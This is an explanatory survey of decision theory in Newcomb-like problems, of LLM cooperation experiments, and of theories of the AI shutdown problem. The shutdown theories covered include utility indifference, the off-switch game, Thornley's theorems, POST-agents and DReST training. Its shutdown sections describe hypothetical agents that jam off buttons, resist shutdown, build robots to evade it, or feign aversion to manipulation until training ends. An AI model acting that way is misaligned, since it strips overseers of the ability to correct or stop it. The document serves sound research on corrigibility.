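| Acts timidly | Hired, worth $100,000 | Not hired, $0 |

Once the interview has started, acting timidly never pays less than acting boldly and sometimes pays $10 more, so causal decision theory favours it. But someone who knows she will be timid looks shy when she comes in and gets nothing. Even if only 55% of candidates act the way they looked, bold ones average about $55,000 and timid ones about $45,000.

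One of Soares's readers objected that a correlation isn't enough, because the smoking lesion problem has one too. The signal has to be something that would have been different if the person had been going to act differently. Soares's definition includes this condition, but it is hard to check whether a facial expression meets it. Another reader imagined a hitchhiker who hears a good argument for not paying only after she reaches town. Her face in the desert can't have revealed a decision that depended on an argument she hadn't heard. A third thought that an agent with a good model of reputation could manage without a new decision theory, since acting badly today loses it opportunities later.

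The candidate may also know how she looked. If she could feel herself blushing at the door, her later boldness gives her no further evidence about her first impression, and EDT, like CDT, recommends timidity. Only FDT still favours boldness, just as only FDT favours one-boxing when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. So even if such interviews are common, they may not be cases where EDT and CDT disagree.

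Soares concedes that people usually do well in such situations. They care about honour, fairness and being liked, which changes what they stand to gain. These motives probably developed among people who dealt with each other repeatedly. They also make the examples weaker evidence against CDT, because CDT can recommend honesty to anyone who values it.

### The case that they are rare

*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that changing some other part of the description often removes the disagreement. Adding reputation or honour is one such change. If we count the candidate's future interviews, or her dislike of being a coward, she may have an ordinary causal reason to be bold.

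Genetic examples may not count as problems like Newcomb's. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) argues that a gene that influences a choice is like a predictor who ensures a correct prediction by interfering with the decision, rather than one who foresees it. It also argues that the theories don't diverge on such problems when they are properly described. Ahmed reached a similar view through the tickle defence.

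If the cases are rare, someone could think one-boxing is correct and still follow CDT, because they would lose very little by it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this argument fails for problems like their seller's offer, in which a follower of CDT pays for a box that is probably empty. The seller makes a profit, so anyone who can predict what a follower of CDT will buy has an incentive to make such an offer, whereas nobody has a reason to become Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away.

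It is unclear whether people often face problems like Newcomb's, because neither side has counted how often they do. Soares relies on examples, and a sceptic can redescribe each one as a different kind of problem. The answer also depends partly on how much people know about themselves. Computer programs are a clearer case, because someone can copy a program exactly or read its code.

### Playing against a copy

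In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players might each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players are the same deterministic program with the same input, they must make the same choice, so they get either 2 points each or 1 point each. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating in this case, but CDT still recommends defecting.

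Problems like Newcomb's are less unusual for AI systems than for people. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that interacting agents often already run on the same language model, partly because users all want one of the few most capable models. But two agents are exact copies only if they also share the same prompt, surrounding software and numerical precision. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If a model cooperates 70% of the time and two copies choose independently, they make the same move only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

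### Programs that read each other

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate regardless of who is right about Newcomb's problem. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, describes a game in which each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program before it moves. Consider the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect". If both players submit it, each gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A follower of CDT can submit this program because its text causes the other program's move.

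The weakness is that one extra space in the text would make the programs defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. They aren't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

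1. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The system in which they search for proofs can establish step 2 for itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The two programs can be written quite differently. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. The same paper describes a stricter program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector.

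Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability, such as 1%, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too.

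These theorems apply only if each player can read the other's code and be sure that it is the code that will run. Nobody can currently prove how a large language model will answer a prompt, and a user may not want to reveal the prompt anyway. Two language-model agents could realistically know only that they have given the same answers to many past questions.

### Telling language models how similar they are

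Kundu and colleagues tested what language models do with that kind of information. They gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above and told them to maximize their own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, and that the other agent knew this. Similarity meant how alike the two reason about the same strategic problem. X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and each model answered ten times at every level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

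| Models | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always, becoming total somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Close to random throughout, rising slowly |

The six models in the first row behaved roughly as an evidentialist would. Suppose a score of s means that the other agent copies the model's choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. The threshold is the same whatever the other agent does when it isn't copying, as long as that is independent of the model's choice. But in a few answers, the model assumed that an agent that doesn't copy will do the opposite.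 Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 75%. A score of 60% therefore justifies cooperation under the first assumption but not the second, which may be part of why the models switched at different points.

In an earlier prompt, Kundu and colleagues told each model only that it was X% similar to its opponent, and the models interpreted this in at least three incompatible ways. The researchers revised the wording until one interpretation predominated. That is reasonable for testing how models respond to a clear statement, but nobody will have revised for clarity the statements that agents encounter elsewhere.

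### What happened when the details changed

Kundu and colleagues ran most of their variations on five of the models: Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma. Only some of the variations should matter to someone reasoning from evidence, so the results indicate whether the models had learned that reasoning or something that resembles it.

The models handled changes to the payoffs well. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50% and had no real effect on their choices. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5, and the reward for defecting alone from 3 to 6, lowers the threshold to 20%. Raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. As expected, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began cooperating almost every time at scores of 10% to 30%.

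Some models did worse when the prompt gave the difference between the agents instead of their similarity. An agent that is 30% different is 70% similar, but with the new wording Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini hardly changed. Adding a third player also made some models do worse. In a game where each player decides whether to pay into a common pool, the calculation again gives a threshold of 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

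The most damaging variation changed the stated source of the score. Kundu and colleagues told the models that it measured agreement on a set of questions, such as moral dilemmas, personality tests or expert-level mathematics. Two of the sources were pure noise. In one, an external process tossed coins for each agent, and the score was the share of tosses that matched. Matching coins are no evidence about how another agent will play, so an evidentialist should ignore them. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as noise, though at a score of 100% one of them cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but wasn't available.

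People make a similar mistake. In a 2004 experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. Because the models make this mistake, much of their cooperation in the main experiment can't be credited to sound evidential reasoning, even though their written reasoning often contains the right calculation. Some of the cooperation seems to be a response to the word "similar".

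The experiment also had a small sample, with ten answers per score. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost and ran them at low reasoning effort where they could. With more room to reason, Gemini switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating, near the calculated switching point. Stronger models may also examine the source of a score more closely.

### Do answers to the puzzle predict play?

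Asking a model about Newcomb's problem is much easier than observing how it deals with other agents. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues built a multiple-choice dataset for this in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some questions test capability and have a right answer whichever decision theory one holds. One is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces the version with transparent boxes. Under EDT, someone who sees the million takes both boxes, so Alice can do better by not looking. Other questions test attitudes, for example on whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that moves second without seeing the first move.

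The paper introducing the dataset reports that more capable models tend to give answers more favourable to EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, lists no test of decision theory, but the company repeated the finding for Claude Fable 5. The correlation between capability and favouring EDT is much weaker among OpenAI's models.

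The dataset can't establish that capable models are becoming evidentialists. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, people who worked on the dataset explain that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of its questions. It contains very few cases like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory recommends abstaining in realistic versions. When someone asks Opus 4.7 directly whether it endorses EDT, it says no. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in 100 answers out of 100.

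Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding some that also measure other things. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the remaining 17, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain the disagreement on those. One of the 13 is a disguised smoking lesion problem in which both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. In one of the excluded questions, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as favouring CDT, but it could easily reflect a view about an assistant's duties.

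None of this is evidence of how models behave, and the little evidence there is doesn't encourage much confidence. Kundu and colleagues gave their five models 150 questions from the dataset and measured how often each pair agreed. Every pair agreed at least 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for random answers. Yet GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, while Gemini and DeepSeek cooperated at high ones. Some of the 62% probably comes from capability questions, which have right answers, so a score based only on attitudes might predict behavior better. A model that cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini because of this agreement would probably get nothing, while GPT 5.4 mini would get 3 points.

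When the five models played each other using these real scores from the decision theory questions, they averaged 1.43 points, on a scale where everyone gets 1 if all defect and 2 if all cooperate. With scores from the moral dilemmas, they averaged 1.73. The decision theory questions produced less cooperation even though they are the most obviously relevant to the game, probably just because the models agreed on them less often. What a score was about had little effect on how the models played.

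There is some evidence of a link in the other direction, from play to stated theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory after reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, in Prisoner's Dilemmas against twins. A model's answer about which theory is correct may therefore partly reflect the games it played in training.

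## What theories has the shutdown problem produced, and what do they assume?

The shutdown problem began as a small part of a larger one. Soares and colleagues wanted AI systems to be corrigible, and for them this meant at least four things:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
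4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares et al. (2015) modelled only shutdown so that they could prove theorems, and wrote five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. Thornley's shorter version drops the condition about building further agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, allows the agent to encourage such requests, and considers only situations in which the agent would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

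| Requirement | Corrigibility | Five button conditions | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told to | Yes | Yes | Yes | If catastrophe threatens |
| Doesn't prevent the order | Yes | Yes | Yes | If catastrophe threatens |
| Doesn't cause the order | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lets programmers change its goals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repairs broken safety measures | Yes | No | No | No |
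| Builds only systems that also obey | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Soares and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for behaviors such as deception or blocking the shutdown button. They thought this would only give it a reason to search for methods that the penalties didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no reason to resist shutdown, and later theories differ mainly in how they try to remove that reason.

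### Paying the agent the difference

An agent has a reason to interfere with the button whenever it expects more utility in one case, pressed or unpressed, than in the other. Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, pays the agent the difference. Let N be the utility function for normal work, S the one that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's first action. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility is:

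N, if nobody presses the button

S + f(a), if somebody does

The correcting term f(a) makes the two cases equally good in expectation:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

When somebody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[S | pressed, a] + f(a). Since f(a) is E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a], the total is E[N | not pressed, a], the same as when nobody presses. The agent's expected utility therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press. The agent still shuts down after a press because f(a) depends only on the first action and doesn't affect later choices.

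Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent could give up 1 unit of normal work to jam the button, which would reduce the chance of a press to 10%.

| | Leave the button | Jam it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 |
| With the correction | 10 | 9 |

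The correction removes the agent's incentive to jam the button, but also its concern about anything else that happens after a press. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machines stop on command would reduce its normal work by 0.01 units, while S would be 1,000 units lower if they kept running after a press. The agent leaves the feature out because f(a) rises by 1,000 to offset that loss. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent won't give up any normal work, however little, to make the systems it builds obey shutdown commands.

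The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to have the button pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[N | not pressed] would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compared this to the old complaint that evidential decision theory has people manage the news, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They thought the machinery problem was harder, because it comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's version avoids it but leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

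Utility indifference fits its original case too closely. It uses a term, f(a), chosen to cancel one incentive in a model with one button, and it fails when the agent can build a second machine.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related approach by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong for agents that learn from rewards. If people keep interrupting such an agent, it may learn to avoid interruptions. Q-learning, a standard learning method, avoids this problem because it values each action as if the agent will always act optimally afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong call such agents safely interruptible. But an agent that ignores future interruptions has no reason to keep its off switch working.

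### Agents that want to shut down

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the agent the goal of being shut down. If the agent escapes human control and reaches its own off button, it will press the button and stop. This works as a tripwire, warning people about a dangerous capability before the agent uses it to hurt anyone.

"Shutdown-Seeking AI", by Goldstein and Robinson, proposes giving an agent the final goal of being shut down. This proposal drops the condition that the agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown, so the agent may misbehave to get people to press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. The proposal also makes the agent less useful, since its operators have to keep the button out of its reach for as long as they want it to work.

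### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted an agent that would prefer to leave its off switch enabled. Their robot tries to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

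Suppose the robot thinks that the act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that the human knows which it is.

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Wait for a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human stops the act exactly when it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The proof parallels an older, well-established result that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation.

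The human's choice has to depend on whether the act is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whether or not the act was good, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot should act at once.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e:

Wait: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting only if e is below 0.4, a threshold that depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot thinks the act has probability p of being good, and p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so it waits only if e is less than 1 − p. It defers only to someone whose chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. A robot that is 95% sure will bypass anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

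Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. In their model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer in important cases. But a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs.

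They wrote that the game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, is meant to stand in for much more complicated situations. Later versions change some of its assumptions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each have private information, and giving either of them more information can make the AI defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for humans who can't compare some of their options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction, which the AI can obey, block or cause.

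### What if the robot is wrong about what to learn?

The robot in the off-switch game may be uncertain about many things, but its designers have correctly specified what it is uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if they make a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which an AI learns what a human values.)

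In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. The AI system doesn't know which case it is in, but the human does and can advise it. In 10% of systems, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the system values the risky action at 2 in one case and 54 in the other. A faulty system therefore takes the risky action whatever the human advises. This action is harmful half the time, so faulty systems cause harm in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected value. Even if the human got 2 in the other 95% of cases, the total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

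Adding a shutdown command helps only if the system is hard-wired to obey it, because the faulty system values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. With hard-wiring, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any system that ignores the advice, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route and the expected value becomes negative again. Carey tried compensating the system for the difference with a simple form of utility indifference. This worked when the detour slightly reduced the system's utility and failed when it slightly increased it, for example because the system could reuse the button's parts.

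Soares and colleagues raised a similar worry before the off-switch game appeared. Suppose the designers tell a system to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain that satisfaction is the right goal.

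This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. Carey accepts the theorem that the robot defers if its designers get its starting beliefs and the possible reward functions right, but in that case the switch is much less important. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depended on one small, carefully checked component.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), by the philosopher Sven Neth, objects to the other half of the argument because an AI agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain it will learn what people prefer. The result about free evidence holds for agents that maximize expected utility and update their beliefs in the standard way. An agent that judged each option by its worst possible outcome would switch itself off rather than consult a human who might make a mistake. That failure is harmless,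 but it shows that the result depends on how the agent makes decisions as well as on what it wants.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley starts from the possibility that people have tried and failed to give an agent the right goals. They might still be able to shut it down if it had no preference about when that happened. Thornley's theorems show that this is hard to arrange for an agent with ordinary preferences.

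The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Preventing makes a press less likely than leaving the button alone, and pressing makes it more likely. Thorstad sets out six conditions for the main theorem:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
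3. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
5. It predicts what it will do later and uses those predictions to choose now.
6. It doesn't care about the act of manipulating the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if it does nothing and 90% if it tries to cause it. The three options then have expected values of 9.2, 6 and 2.8.

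The agent could still leave the button alone if it had no preference between the two prospects. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone offered two identical envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either envelope would make them prefer it. Someone torn between a career as an accountant and one as a clown probably has a preferential gap, because adding a dollar to either salary wouldn't make them prefer that career. An agent's preferences are complete if they have no such gaps, and a second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference between the two prospects.

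Suppose a money-making agent prefers a long life in which it earns $2 to an equally long one in which it earns $1. If it is indifferent between some shorter life and the $1 life, it must prefer the $2 life to the shorter one. If it is instead indifferent between the shorter life and the $2 life, it must prefer the shorter life to the $1 life. So it can be indifferent in at most one of the two comparisons. Adding lives in which it earns $3, $4 and so on produces more preferences about when to shut down, and each may give the agent a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

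*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the older negative results to agents that act over many steps with incomplete information about their situation. In its model, an agent receives no reward after it switches off, but it still receives positive reward in some states that people would call catastrophic. An agent that only maximizes its expected reward therefore has no reason to switch off even in those states.

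### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness instead of looking for better goals. The paper proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

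Here "preference" describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. Thornley has also developed a way to train simple agents to choose this way.

Thornley argues that a POST-agent need not resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Every real option therefore gives each possible trajectory length some chance. Allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of a short trajectory and resisting only 1%, but neither rules out a short or a long one. The agent is choosing between two gambles over the same lengths, and POST doesn't require it to be neutral between those.

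To work out how a POST-agent will choose, Thornley adds the condition that an agent that lacks a preference between some prospects won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a customer with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel won't bribe the owner to favour pistachio. Since a POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, it won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

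Consider an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip in both rows. Thornley prefers POST to theories that rely on good goals mainly because POST works even when the agent has a goal nobody wanted, such as making paperclips.

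The reasoning looks like the student's bad argument for not studying, which ignored that studying would make her preferred result more likely. Thornley replies that the POST-agent has no corresponding preference, since it doesn't care whether its life is long or short. This defends the agent's consistency well, but Thorstad objects that ignoring the benefits of a longer life can make the agent much less useful.

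### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for short lives and the other for long ones. Suppose an agent earning money for its user can exploit an opportunity now for $1, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Thornley wants it to invest when early shutdown is unlikely, and so derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+:

choose X over Y if the sum, over all lengths l, of u_l(X) is greater than the sum of u_l(Y)

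Here u_l(X) is the expected utility of X given that the agent's life has length l. An ordinary maximizer multiplies each u_l(X) by the probability of that length under X, but a Neutrality+ agent does not. Exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 2.

The derivation also requires the agent to have transitive preferences and to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility among lives of the same length. If the agent is indifferent between two gambles that give each length the same chance, it must remain indifferent after both are mixed with the same third gamble. The designers also have to fix how much a dollar in a short life counts against a dollar in a long one, which they do by training the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of gambles. They can use this to make the agent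 act as though early shutdown had a 1% chance, or any other fixed chance, even if it knows that its actions change the real probability.

Neutrality+ improves on utility indifference, which makes an agent act as if shutdown will never happen. A Neutrality+ agent can give early shutdown some weight, so it has some reason to care what happens in that case.

### When resisting is cheap

Thornley's conclusion that such agents allow shutdown also requires that, for each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length of time before shutdown and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because an agent could use the time and energy that resisting takes to make paperclips instead.

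The exceptions include accidents. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. With several separate buttons, such an accident would be unlikely to prevent shutdown.

A harder exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that surviving after resisting would mean it is very powerful, and that it would then expect to make 10 paperclips. With equal weights, resisting now scores 0 + 10 and allowing still scores 4, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after hardly any effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token attempt. In his example, this reduces the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 89.99%. The answer is clever, but it relies on a particular guess about what the agent would infer from its own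 survival.

Neutrality+ doesn't stop agents from managing the news either. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent earns $1 in each of the first two periods. A coin toss decides whether it can earn $3 in a third, but if it can, people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown only if the $3 was available, so that a long life would more often include the $3. A free robot raises the score from 4.5 to 5.33, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, the score falls to 3.33 and the agent doesn't. On these figures, it would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects the costs to be high enough in practice to deter agents, and thinks people can raise them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

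### Can someone exploit an agent with gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences choose dominated strategies, meaning that they end up with something worse than they could have had. Suppose someone prefers mint chocolate chip ice cream to plain mint but has no preference between either of them and pistachio. She swaps mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. She is now worse off than when she started, although neither swap went against her preferences. A capable agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences to avoid it, and would then care again about when it shut down.

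In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that the loss comes from how the person chooses, not from the gaps. Under Petersen's rule, an agent choosing among currently acceptable plans avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. The ice-cream eater may still take the pistachio, but then refuses the plain mint because she could have kept the mint chocolate chip. Petersen proves that agents following a version of this rule never foreseeably choose a dominated plan, even under uncertainty.

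Refusing the second swap may look like a preference for pistachio over mint, and an agent that built up enough of these apparent preferences might behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay at the start. Some real trammelling can occur when options appear that the agent hadn't known about, but Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit on how much.

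Thornley's simpler answer is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, because it lets past events affect what one prefers now. Thornley replies that it doesn't matter whether the agent is irrational in this sense, as long as people can build it. That is fair when the aim is to design an agent rather than to say what is rational. The replies show that an agent can keep its gaps without being exploited, but they don't show whether a trained agent will use such a rule.

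### What does a request tell the agent?

Thorstad accepts Thornley's theorem but denies that it shows how agents would behave when people asked them to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when asked. The request changes the dog's preference, and the theorem concerns an agent that hasn't received a request.

Thorstad thinks that if people can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button, their request is evidence of danger, because people who urgently ask a system to stop probably know about some threat. Thorstad also thinks the request changes what the agent would be doing, since manipulating the button would now go against what someone has asked. An agent that cares about human preferences may object to that even if it doesn't mind manipulating a button in general. Such an agent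 violates Thornley's sixth condition.

In the off-switch game, a human's request to stop can be strong evidence that the robot's act is harmful. The robot started out 60% confident that the act was good. If a human who is wrong 10% of the time asks it to stop, the chance that the act is harmful rises from 40% to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%. The act's expected value is then about −7, so the robot would switch itself off.

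That calculation works only because the robot is trying to do what the human wants. A paperclip maximizer that receives the same request learns that people are likely to press the button, and perhaps that they dislike its factory, but neither gives it a reason to want fewer paperclips. Carey's faulty system similarly received the human's advice but still valued the harmful action at 54. Thornley had also argued, before Thorstad's paper, that it may be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating the button. Trainers might miss subtle manipulation, the agent might learn to avoid only the methods they penalized, or it might pretend to have the aversion until training ended.

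Thorstad anticipates this kind of reply and says it needs its own argument. He argues that an agent can fail to do everything we want and still care enough about us not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The dog is sometimes disobedient, but "he will not eat me". This is a good objection to anyone who cites the theorem as evidence that most advanced agents will resist shutdown, because the theorem doesn't establish which goals agents will have. It is a weaker objection to POST, which Thornley offers as a third line of defence in case full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown both fail.

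## Do solutions to the shutdown problem work beyond the button?

Thornley's POST proposal calls for agents with no preference about how long they run, but the theory behind it doesn't establish that such agents can be trained. Ordinary training pushes agents toward preferring to run longer, because an agent that keeps running can usually collect more reward.

### Rewarding variety

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that removes this advantage. They tested it in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins until its time runs out. Stepping on a certain square, the delay button, gives the agent more time. In a typical grid, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent rewarded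 for the value of its coins will learn to press the button every time.

The new reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), pays less for a length the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent plays a series of games in the same grid, and the reward for picking up a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a game of the length it chose. The current game is number i in the series, a is the number of earlier games of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

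Dividing by m gives the best short game and the best long game the same reward, 1, in the first game. With λ at 0.9, if the agent plays a long game first, the reward for the best long game falls to 0.95 and the reward for the best short game rises to 1.05. After ten long games in a row, the rewards are 0.59 for the long game and 1.69 for the short one.

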